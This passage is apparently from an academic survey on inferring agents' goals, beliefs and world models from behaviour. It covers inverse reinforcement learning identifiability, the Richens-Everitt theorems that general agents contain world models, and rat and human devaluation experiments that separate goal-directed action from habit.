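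These cases reflect a more general worry that such measures confuse having a goal with being able to achieve it. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a partial remedy by Tom Everitt and colleagues. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. Matching that level scores 1, and random performance scores 0. An agent that measures blocks badly will not build the tallest tower from them, but it scores 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows. A mouse whose sense of smell could lead it to cheese on at most 80% of runs would also score 1 if it got the cheese on 80%. Researchers using this approach must first establish the agent's abilities, and a score above 1 means that they have misjudged those abilities.

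MacDermott and colleagues only partly answer Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely to describe a goal. The score can compare two descriptions only when they predict different behaviour, as it did with the narrower region in the windy grid, and somebody must still decide which descriptions to try. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's score may be misleadingly low if the agent pursues something nobody thought to measure.

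Their paper does not address the objection about several agents. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that can both smell the cheese and watch each other. If each mouse's choice depends on the other's, the causal diagram contains a loop, which the method does not allow. We can remove the loop by dividing time into steps, so that each mouse reacts to what the other did in the previous step. But the mice may also be reasoning about each other. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but they need assumptions about what the mice know and whether they are cooperating, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. We could treat one mouse as part of the other's surroundings and calculate a score, but it would apply only to that opponent.

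MacDermott and colleagues can accept much of Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that measures of goal-directedness are not objective. They describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. Observers who agree on the variables, the environment and the class of utility functions will calculate the same score. But they cannot determine from the score whether the system contains a represented goal, which is why MacDermott and colleagues think that examining the system's internal mechanisms could have advantages.

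### Which reward?

Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning assume that an agent is pursuing something and try to infer what it is from the agent's behaviour. Reinforcement learning turns a reward function into a policy, and this method works backwards from a policy to a reward function that would explain it. Stuart Russell introduced the idea in 1998. Researchers usually also assume that the agent's behaviour is optimal, or nearly so.

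Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity that let more than one reward fit the same behaviour. They call the first "representational" and consider it harmless. For example, a reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal, so observation can never rule out that the agent is indifferent. Rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it also changes no choices. They are concerned with the second kind, "experimental" ambiguity, which arises when the agent has not yet faced a choice where two substantively different rewards favour different actions.

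In one example, a mouse takes the shortest path to a square $x$ from wherever it starts. It may value only $x$, or it may also value another square, $y$, a little less, and go through $y$ when that doesn't make the journey longer. We can test this by moving the walls. If the mouse goes to $y$ when $y$ is at most 4 steps away and $x$ is at least 11, it values $y$ too, and we can infer something about how much from the distances.

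Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can identify the reward to any desired accuracy. Their procedure closely resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's calibration. It first finds the best and worst states through a knockout tournament, in which the agent chooses between staying in one state and moving to another. Then, in every remaining state, it lets the agent either stay or take a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds after each choice. Because the experimenter can test every state at once, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states, about 10 environments are enough to find the best state, another 10 to find the worst, and 10 more to estimate every other reward to within 0.001.

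This requires strong assumptions. The experimenter must be able to send the agent from any state to any other with any probability, and must see what it would do in every state. The agent must also understand how each new environment works and act optimally in it. Amin and Singh call such control unrealistic, so they also study an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid, where one square is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, their best estimate of the rewards was still wrong by more than 5 for some square. They prove that an experimenter limited to certain environments can do nearly as well as possible by always choosing the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining candidate rewards. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the same idea of choosing a sequence of environments for an expert to act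 in.

The procedure also assumes that there is a reward to find. Suppose it is applied to a controller that always takes action 1, whatever the environment. In the tournament, action 1 means staying put, so the procedure ranks whichever state it examines as the better one. In the gambles, action 1 means accepting, so it rates every other state as equal to the worst. The result would be that the controller values one arbitrary state and nothing else. This is consistent with Amin and Singh's theorem, which does not cover indifferent agents, but an observer who took the result at face value would wrongly attribute a goal to a lookup table.

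Observing an agent that makes mistakes can tell us more than observing a perfect one, because an agent usually makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. But we have to know how error-prone the agent is. Under the formula with $\beta$, a runner that goes left 80% of the time could have a utility difference of 0.5 between the foods and a $\beta$ of 2.77, or a difference of 1 and a $\beta$ of 1.39. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats two rewards as indistinguishable if they produce the same policy under the assumed model of how the agent chooses. Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what we want the reward for. If we only want to compute the best policy, any reward with the same best policies as the true one will do.

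Ambiguity in the inferred reward matters more when we use the reward to predict a different kind of agent. People are often impatient about short delays but fairly patient about long ones, and the discounting in standard reinforcement learning models does not reproduce this. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that, in nearly all environments, two rewards can fit such an agent's behaviour equally well and still imply different policies for an agent with standard discounting. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) recommends describing the ambiguity that remains under each set of assumptions, rather than adding assumptions until only one reward is left.

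### Planners and rewards

Suppose we don't know how rational the agent is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a planner as whatever turns an agent's reward function into its policy, including all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy $\pi$ and has to split it into a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

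An agent's behaviour can always be explained by at least three combinations of a planner and a reward function. Suppose a runner in a T-maze turns left. A rational runner gets a reward of 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right, and picks the action with the higher reward. An anti-rational runner gets −1 for turning left and 0 for turning right, and picks the action with the lower reward. An indifferent runner gets no reward for either turn, and its planner turns left regardless. Any reward function fits the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. More observation cannot settle which pair is correct, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

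Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, as Armstrong and Mindermann show. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward gives the policy, and a few more lines of code can then produce each of the three pairs above. For the rational pair, the added code gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and a planner that picks the highest reward. All three pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Turning a sensible pair into its opposite is even easier, since it only requires negating both the reward and the planner's input. The new pair describes an agent that hates everything we thought it wanted and is systematically bad at avoiding it.

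Simplicity may even count against a realistic account of a person, because such an account would have to include the details of their biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. An account that settles all these matters contains information that is not in the policy, so Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is longer than the three simple pairs.

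They also consider other measures of simplicity. A penalty for slow programs would count against the rational pair, which has to run the policy once for every possible action, but not against the indifferent planner, which ignores its reward and runs the policy only once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not others that use one trick in half of the situations and another in the rest.

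The result is a weaker argument against the idea that a system contains a goal than it might seem. For a chess program that searches for moves that lead to checkmate, the shortest program for its policy may well be the search itself. If so, the "indifferent" pair consists of a reward of 0 and a planner that searches for checkmate, so the goal is in the planner instead of the reward. The policy and a preference for short programs are not enough to determine the correct division between what the agent wants and how it chooses.

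People nevertheless attribute goals to one another all the time, and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they cannot have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Amin and Singh make an assumption of this kind when they require the agent to be optimal, which excludes the anti-rational runner by definition.

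Evidence about how an agent works could also help us infer its goals. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were even stronger. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. She calls in both cases, although the two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. If we could read her decision procedure, we would see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is high, or from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is low. We would still have to establish that the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance. Armstrong and Mindermann add that in practice we could also watch Alice when she knows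 what Bob is holding.

### When beliefs are unknown too

Alice's two possible goals came with two different beliefs about who would win. We can often treat an animal's goal as known. If we assume that a dog wants food, we can learn from its movements where it thinks the food is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we often know neither the goals nor the beliefs of a language model, so many different combinations of the two could explain its behaviour. A person's actions can show which of two contradictory statements they believe, but a model that only talks gives us no other behaviour to compare with its words. The paper suggests that models that act, such as coding agents, may provide better evidence.

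Knowing an agent's goal is not always enough to predict its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far an observer can predict an agent in a new situation when the observer knows its goal but not its beliefs. They assume that the agent has a model of how the world works and chooses whatever that model predicts will bring the highest expected utility. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer has seen it act.

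One example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and whose goal is for patients to recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can observe. The system then treats patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows who recovers under each treatment, according to two possible internal models.

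| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual result, both models (0 / 1) | With second drug, first model (0 / 1) | With second drug, second model (0 / 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who recover | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

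Without the second drug, the two models predict the same results, and treatment 1 is better according to both. With the second drug, treatment 1 is still better according to the first model, by 0.8 to 0.2, but treatment 0 is better according to the second model, by 0.8 to 0.4. An observer who has only seen the system treat patients without the second drug, however many, cannot tell which model it has, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose when patients take the second drug.

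Bellot and colleagues also work out the limits for every model that fits the observations. The drug changes nothing for patients whose blood pressure was already 1, who make up two fifths of the total. Among them, treatment 1 cures everyone and treatment 0 cures half, so they contribute $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$ to the advantage of treatment 1. The observations do not show what the drug would do for the remaining three fifths. At worst, treatment 0 would cure all of them and treatment 1 none, and at best the reverse. The advantage that the system expects from treatment 1 therefore lies between

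$$0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.$$

The observer can rule out a treatment only by showing that the other one has a positive advantage even in the worst case. The worst-case advantage is −0.4 for treatment 1 and −0.8 for treatment 0, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

Observation still narrows the range, which would otherwise run from −1 to 1. If nearly all patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and one treatment worked much better for them, the worst case could be positive and the system would be predictable. Watching the system in several environments where it is grounded can narrow the range further. Weaker assumptions widen it. If the system's model is only approximately correct about the observed environment, the two worst cases become −0.55 and −0.88 in the example Bellot and colleagues calculate. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system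 that pursues its own idea of health instead of recovery as doctors measure it. If at least 90% of the patients who recover by the doctors' measure also count as healthy by the system's, the worst cases are −0.64 and −0.82. If we know nothing about how the two measures are related, both worst cases fall to −1 and we can infer nothing from the system's behaviour.

Some of a system's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, however much we observe. Bellot and colleagues prove this for beliefs about a kind of fairness that compares the result a person gets with the result they would have got as a member of another group. Whatever the system does, its behaviour is compatible with a belief that its decisions are fair in this sense.

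All these results assume that a world model guides the system's behaviour, and Bellot and colleagues do not test whether one does. They say that their causal models describe the system's decision-making mathematically and make no claim about its architecture. If a medical version of controller B stored a score of 0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.6 for treatment 1, it would make the same choices as the system in the example, and would keep choosing treatment 1 when patients took the second drug. An observer using this framework could describe it as believing the first model in the table, even though it has no information about blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues support their assumption partly by citing Richens and Everitt's theorem that agents that can solve tasks in many environments must have learned a causal model of them.

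## Whether competent behaviour requires an internal model

Bellot and colleagues showed that an observer who has only seen the medical system treat patients without the second drug cannot predict how it will treat patients who take it. Suppose instead that the observer has seen the system do well with the second drug, in a different hospital, and after every other change anyone could make to the patients. It is hard to see how the system could do this without information about how the treatments, blood pressure and recovery are connected. This is the best case for inferring something about an agent's internals from its behaviour, and two theorems make it precise.

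### Coping with every change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision. Its score depends on the decision and on features of the environment, some of which the agent may not observe. A causal model of the environment specifies which features directly affect which others, and how probable each value of a feature is given its direct causes. An experimenter can shift the environment by fixing a feature at some value, changing its values according to a rule, hiding some of the agent's observations, or picking one of these changes at random. The experimenter tells the agent which shift has occurred, and the agent has to respond without further training.

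The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for the shifted environment. If its regret is zero under every such shift, its policies determine the causal model of everything that affects the utility, including features the agent never observes. If its regret is at most $\delta$, they determine an approximation in which each probability is off by at most some $\gamma(\delta)$. This bound is zero when $\delta$ is zero and grows linearly for small $\delta$. The approximation may leave out weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a low-regret policy for every shift.

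The result assumes that we know the utility function, that no single decision is best in all environments, and that the decision does not change any feature that affects the utility. A system that labels scans meets this last condition, but a runner in a maze does not. The result holds for "almost all" environments, because in a few finely balanced ones a feature can change without affecting the expected utility of any decision.

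### Finding the switch point

The proof finds the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose an infection is either sensitive or resistant. Treatment 1 cures every sensitive infection and no resistant ones, while treatment 0 cures 30% of both kinds. A cure has a utility of 1. In a new ward, an unknown share $p$ of infections is sensitive, and the agent chooses treatment 1. If the agent is choosing well, this shows only that $p$ is at least 0.3.

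To learn more, we can mix in some cases that favour treatment 0. With probability $q$ we leave the patient's infection as it is, and otherwise we make it resistant (in a simulation, one hopes). Treatment 1 now has an expected utility of $qp$, while treatment 0 still has 0.3. As we lower $q$, the agent will switch treatments at the point $q^*$ where the two are equal:

$$q^* p = 0.3, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{0.3}{q^*}.$$

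If the agent switches at $q^* = 0.5$, then $p = 0.6$, so it is choosing as if treatment 1 cures 60% of patients in this ward.

Now suppose we give every patient in the ward an antibiotic beforehand, and the agent switches at 0.75 instead. Then $p = 0.4$, so the agent acts as if the earlier antibiotic makes resistance more common. Richens and Everitt's proof repeats this procedure for one feature after another, starting with those that directly affect the utility and working back to their causes.

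An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If its regret is never more than $\delta$, the two treatments can differ by at most $\delta$ where it switches. For a switch at 0.5, $p$ is then between $0.6 - 2\delta$ and $0.6 + 2\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.02, the true share is between 56% and 64%.

This reverses von Neumann and Morgenstern's calibration, which used known probabilities to find utilities. We cannot find both this way. If we did not know how much the agent valued treatment 0, a switch at 0.5 would fit both a $p$ of 0.6 with a value of 0.3 and a $p$ of 0.8 with a value of 0.4.

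### Achieving many goals

The second theorem concerns agents whose actions do change their environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the probability $P$ of moving from one state to another after a given action never changes, that there are at least two actions, and that the agent does not choose at random.

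A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each to be achieved now, at the next step or eventually. It can also offer a choice of several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent receives a goal as input, and its success rate must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible for every goal of depth up to $n$. From the policy of any such agent we can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

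$$|\hat P - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and goals of depth 201, the error is at most 0.05 if the agent is optimal. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal one, the limit rises to 0.16, but it falls to 0.016 if the agent maintains that success rate at a depth of 20,001. Agents can still be inaccurate about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, even an optimal agent at depth 201 could be wrong by 0.003, which is three times the probability.

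The extraction procedure again relies on finding where the runner's choice switches. Suppose a lever sometimes delivers cheese. We give the runner a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: turn left, then pull the lever ten times and get cheese at most $k$ times; or turn right, then pull it ten times and get cheese more than $k$ times. The first turn doesn't affect the lever, so the best the runner can do is pick the more likely result. If the lever delivers cheese 70% of the time, the chance of getting it at most six times is 35%, and the chance of getting it at most seven times is 62%. A good runner will turn right when $k$ is 6 or less and left when $k$ is 7 or more. The switch to left comes at 7, so we divide 7 by the ten pulls and estimate the probability as 0.7. More pulls give a finer estimate, but each adds two subgoals (go to the lever and pull it, then get or not get cheese),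 which is why accuracy depends on depth.

The theorem does not cover agents that look only one step ahead. If the runner must get cheese with its next action and has two levers, its choice shows only that one lever is at least as likely to produce cheese as the other. The probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for one-step goals puts no limits on any transition probability, because the same policy would also be perfect in a world where all actions had the same effects. The T-maze is a one-step choice, which is why controller A can choose perfectly there.

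Coping with changed environments takes more knowledge than achieving many goals in one environment. Suppose a light and a buzzer always come on together. An agent needs to know only how its actions affect the pair to achieve goals that involve them. It also needs to know whether the light sets off the buzzer or the buzzer sets off the light if it is to cope when someone disconnects the light. Richens and colleagues conclude that the 2024 theorem requires an agent to have strictly more knowledge than their own theorem does.

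### What the agent must contain

These theorems establish more than Savage's does. An observer using his theorem might attribute detailed beliefs to an agent that chooses at random and has learned nothing, whereas Richens and colleagues recover the actual behaviour of the environment, to within a known error. Their theorems also improve on Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" of 1970. The policy in that theorem could take the same action in every state, and so model nothing, although people often cite the theorem as proof that any good controller must contain a model of the system it controls.

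Richens and colleagues tested their procedure on agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But the agents already had explicit world models and used them to choose actions. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but it does not show that agents built without a model acquire one.

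The procedure only queries the policy. It shows that the agent's answers together contain the transition probabilities, but not that any part of the agent stores them in one place or uses them. Richens and colleagues say they have proved nothing about whether the agent uses the model to plan. The procedure would also recover the probabilities from a lookup table with an entry for every goal and every history, similar to Block's conversation machine.

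For the goals used in the proof, the table would not need to be large. The test environments have 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. If we ask about 100 values of $k$ for each transition, the table needs 200,000 entries for the first action, each a choice between two actions. We could shrink it to 2,000 numbers by storing, for each transition, only the value of $k$ at which the choice switches. These numbers are estimates of the transition probabilities, so the compressed table is a list of what each action does.

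The agent would still have to carry out its chosen option, but this takes no skill. Cifuentes (2026) points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that these goals have no time limit, so moving at random after the first step is as good as any other strategy. An agent with 2,000 stored numbers and a rule for comparing them with $k$ could therefore move at random and still answer every question correctly. It would have a world model, because the numbers are information about how actions change the environment, but it would never use them to work out a route. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if speed counted as well as success.

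The 2025 theorem also takes the agent's goal as given. A satellite navigation system can find a good route to almost any address but has no destination of its own. An agent that passes Richens and colleagues' test may similarly have no goals until someone supplies one. Conversely, an agent with a single goal of its own might fail the test because it has learned nothing about parts of the world that don't affect that goal. The 2024 theorem does not show that agents have goals either, since it assumes that we know the utility function and that the agent performs well as measured by it.

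### Extensions from 2026

Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds for agents that act partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. Above that, an agent could toss a coin between the two options every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that cannot fully observe their environment, with the odd consequence that even an agent that sees nothing must know the transition probabilities. This is because the goals refer to the real state of the world, so the agent has to bet on events it cannot see and may succeed without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

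*World Models in Pieces* (2026) drops the assumption that the agent is good at every goal. If an agent does well enough on a set of goals designed around one particular transition, its policy determines an estimate of that transition's probability. The weaker assumption suits real agents better, as they may know some parts of their environment well and others hardly at all.

Both original theorems allow us to tell the agent which shift or goal it faces. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) remove the label for the environment, so the agent must use its experience to work out which environment it is in, and remember it. Suppose two mazes have identical junctions, but the cheese is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent passes a clue on its way. They prove that if the agent does well in both mazes, its memory at the junction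 must usually differ between them. Suppose it always reaches the junction, a wrong turn lowers its score by 0.5, and it falls short of the best possible score by at most 0.05. Ignoring discounting, an observer who could read its memory at the junction could then tell which maze it was in at least 90% of the time.

Unlike the earlier theorems, this result concerns the agent's internal state at the moment of choice. But a memory that held only "turn left" or "turn right" would satisfy it. To recover how the environment works from the memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory contains enough to estimate how well each action would do on a set of extra goals, chosen to test predictions about the next state. That comes close to assuming that the memory contains a world model. Yamin and colleagues also report that in 2025 Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the 2024 theorem to sequences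 of decisions.

### The argument from limited size

Storage limits make a lookup table for all the goals in the 2025 theorem implausible, as they did for controller A's enlarged table. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Even with two possible subgoals at each step, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sequences of ten. A goal can accept any set of these sequences, so there are $2^{1024}$ goals, or about $10^{308}$. The number of transition probabilities does not grow with depth. A network of ordinary size that did well on all these goals would have to compute its answers from parts that many goals share.

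This argument doesn't require testing every goal. If we draw goals at random from a set far too large to store, and the network does well on nearly all of them, it is very unlikely to be looking up stored answers. But the goals have to be drawn from the whole set. Cifuentes shows that goals offering a choice of just two sequences are enough to recover the transition probabilities, and the two-subgoal example has only about half a million of those goals at depth ten, few enough for a large network to memorise.

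Even if the network must compute, it need not plan. Imagine a maze with 100 places and four possible moves from each. For every place, move and destination, an agent stores the number of steps remaining after that move, which takes 40,000 numbers. At each step, it picks the move with the fewest steps remaining. It can follow any itinerary of ten destinations, of which there are $10^{20}$, without looking more than one move ahead. A map of the maze is easy to extract from the agent's table, because a zero means that a move leads straight to the destination. The agent therefore has information about which moves lead where and uses it to reach its destinations, but it worked out the routes during training and now only looks up the results.

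The size argument supports a stronger conclusion if the maze keeps changing. Suppose 30 of its corridors can each be open or shut, and the agent sees which are open before it starts. There are $2^{30}$ possible layouts, more than a billion, and a separate table for each would take about 43 trillion numbers. A much smaller network that found short routes in nearly all of them would have to work out at least part of each route from the layout it sees. It might imagine several routes and compare them, which would be planning. It might instead spread a signal outwards from the destination through the open corridors and then follow the signal back, without forming a complete route. Both methods could fit in a small network and produce the same moves, so we would have to look inside the network to find out which one the agent uses.

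## Behavioural tests that separate goals from habits

A small network that finds its way through a changing maze may be comparing routes or following a spreading signal, and its moves can look the same either way. Behavioural tests can more easily show whether an agent acts because of what it expects to get or because the action has been rewarded before. Psychologists have run such tests on rats since the early 1980s. They change the value of an outcome, or the effect of an action, and see whether the animal still performs the action before it has had a chance to relearn.

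### Putting the runner off cheese

In an outcome devaluation test, controllers A, B and C are first trained in the T-maze until they always turn left for the cheese. The runner is then fed cheese elsewhere and made ill afterwards until it refuses to eat any more, and is returned to the junction. C now values cheese at 0 and water at 0.5. It still predicts cheese on the left and water on the right, so it turns right on its first run. A and B still turn left, because A's table still has its one entry and B's score for turning left is still 1, as B has not turned left since the illness.

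If we left the cheese in the maze, B would soon behave like C. Turning left would bring a reward of 0, so a score that moves halfway towards the latest reward would drop from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. After these two runs, B would go for the water. An experimenter who saw only the average of 20 runs could hardly tell the two controllers apart. Psychologists therefore run the test without any food, which they call testing in extinction.

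Leaving the arms empty creates another problem, because finding nothing on the left lowers B's score just as fast as finding unwanted cheese. The experiment therefore needs a comparison group. In the usual rodent design, described in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, half of the animals come to dislike the food they worked for, and the other half go through a similar procedure with a different food. If the animals were B runners, both groups would lose interest in the left arm at the same rate, but if they were C runners, the groups would differ from the first run, because only one has stopped wanting cheese. Experimenters can also train each animal on two levers that deliver different foods and then devalue one food. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, point out that this controls for any general effect of the illness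 or the missing food on the animal's willingness to work.

### Rats at the lever

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the standard version of the test. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that a rat that no longer wants a food should press the lever less only if it knows that pressing produces that food and uses the food's current value in deciding whether to press. These are the belief and the desire that Heyes and Dickinson require.

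Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, describe Adams's procedure. Rats learned to press a lever for food. Adams then paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and returned the rats to the lever, which no longer delivered food. Rats with moderate training pressed less, as a goal-directed agent would. Rats whose training had continued long after they learned the task kept pressing, even though they no longer wanted the food. In Adams's 1982 experiments, moderate training meant 100 rewarded presses and long training meant 500.

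Habits can also form with less practice, depending on how the rat earns its food. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses, so a rat that presses twice as fast eats about twice as much. On a variable-interval schedule, food becomes available after an unpredictable delay, and extra presses before then earn nothing. Rats trained on interval schedules form habits sooner. A likely reason is that they rarely experience a connection between how much they press and how much they eat.

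Overtrained rats still seem to have the information they fail to use. Smith and Graybiel report that disabling the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that habits depend on, makes habitual behaviour sensitive to the outcome again. *Hierarchical Action Control* suggests that a habitual response can finish before the slower, goal-directed process begins, so disabling the habit gives that process time to act. Overtrained rats also stop quickly if each press delivers the food that now disgusts them. Their persistence during the test is therefore evidence about what controlled the pressing then, not about everything they have learned. The same would apply to a network that failed a devaluation test.

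A failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one because failing means finding no difference between two groups. "Hierarchical Action Control" notes that an animal may keep pressing a lever because it is confused, has forgotten which food the lever gives, or has trouble combining what it knows with what it wants. Its behaviour would then look habitual even though it was pursuing a goal badly.

### Changing what the action does

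Experimenters can instead leave the food's value alone and change how much the action matters. One measure of this is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{food} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{food} \mid \text{no press}).$$

Suppose a press brings food 10% of the time and waiting never does, so that $\Delta P = 0.1$. If the experimenter now also gives food on 10% of the occasions when the rat waits, $\Delta P$ falls to 0. Food follows a press as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely. Psychologists call this contingency degradation, and a goal-directed animal should stop pressing. In a harsher version called omission, pressing cancels food that would otherwise have come, as pecking did for the pigeon in Heyes and Dickinson's example.

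These tests are harder to interpret than devaluation because the animal has to experience the new arrangement and can relearn while doing so. If B keeps a score for waiting as well as for pressing, free food will raise the score for waiting until B stops pressing, even if B never knew what pressing does. Simulations in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) show this problem. An agent first trained for between 100 and 2,000 trials in which pressing had a 50% chance of yielding a reward of 1 and "leisure" always yielded 0.1. In the omission phase, pressing yielded nothing and leisure yielded 0.6 on average. The agent had 750 trials of this before the final measurement of how often it pressed, and a controller of type B could learn a great deal in that time. Persistent pressing after such a test shows that practice has made a habit slow to change, but an agent can stop pressing without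 having predicted anything.

Smith and Graybiel describe a quicker test in a plus-shaped maze. A rat starts in the south arm and learns to turn right to find food in the east arm. The experimenters then start it in the north arm. A rat that has learned where to go turns left, as rats often do after ordinary training. A rat that has learned a movement turns right into the west arm, as overtrained rats may do. A left turn rules out a fixed movement, but the rat could still have a habit of approaching whatever it can see beyond the east arm. A left turn is therefore weaker evidence than devaluation that the rat is after the food.

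### Five failures in people

De Wit and colleagues tried to produce habits in healthy people through long practice, in five experiments between 2011 and 2016. In the first, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a shock. A white square on the left of a screen meant a shock to the left wrist unless they pressed the left pedal, and a square on the right worked the same way for the right wrist. During training, 36 students saw each signal twice and the other 38 saw each signal 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants that this wrist would receive no more shocks. Nobody received any shocks in the nine test trials that followed. Someone acting on a goal should have pressed only when the signal was for the wrist that was still connected, while someone acting from habit should have pressed for both.

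The second experiment replaced the shocks with a loud noise. The third rewarded correct responses and then told people which rewards had lost their value. The last two tried to replicate the only earlier study de Wit and colleagues knew of in which overtraining had produced habits in people. In that study, by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, 16 people practised pressing keys for snacks for one day and 15 for three days. The three-day group kept pressing more than the one-day group for a snack they had just eaten their fill of. De Wit and colleagues used at least 24 people per group. Long practice did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of their five experiments.

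The simplest explanation may be that people who know the rules of a short laboratory task don't need habits to do it. De Wit and colleagues also conclude that if practice does not make healthy people keep responding for devalued outcomes, weak goal-directed control may explain this behaviour in people with compulsive disorders better than strong habits do.

More recent work has cast doubt on the tests. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that the alternative test did no better, even in the harsher form in which responding prevents the reward. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, describe the opposite error. If the procedure has not made the outcome worthless, a person who keeps responding may still want it, and the experimenter will mistake a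 goal-directed action for a habit. Experimenters therefore need separate evidence that the subject no longer values the outcome, such as a rat refusing the food when it is freely offered.

### Stored predictions that pass the test

An agent can pass the devaluation test without planning. One way is to store a successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. It is a table of how often the agent expects to visit each later state if it carries on with its current policy. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define it as

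$$M^\pi(s,\tilde s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{I}[s_{t+1}=\tilde s] \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the agent is in state $\tilde s$ at that step and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ makes later visits count for less. To value a state, the agent multiplies each expected visit by the reward for being there and adds up the results:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{\tilde s} M^\pi(s,\tilde s)\,R(\tilde s).$$

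In a longer maze, the left door leads to a red room and then through a passage to the cheese, while the right door leads to a blue room and then to the water. If we ignore $\gamma$, the table gives one expected visit to the cheese after going left and one to the water after going right. Left is worth 1 and right is worth 0.5. If the cheese loses its value, the agent multiplies the same predictions by the new rewards, gets 0 for left and 0.5 for right, and immediately goes right.

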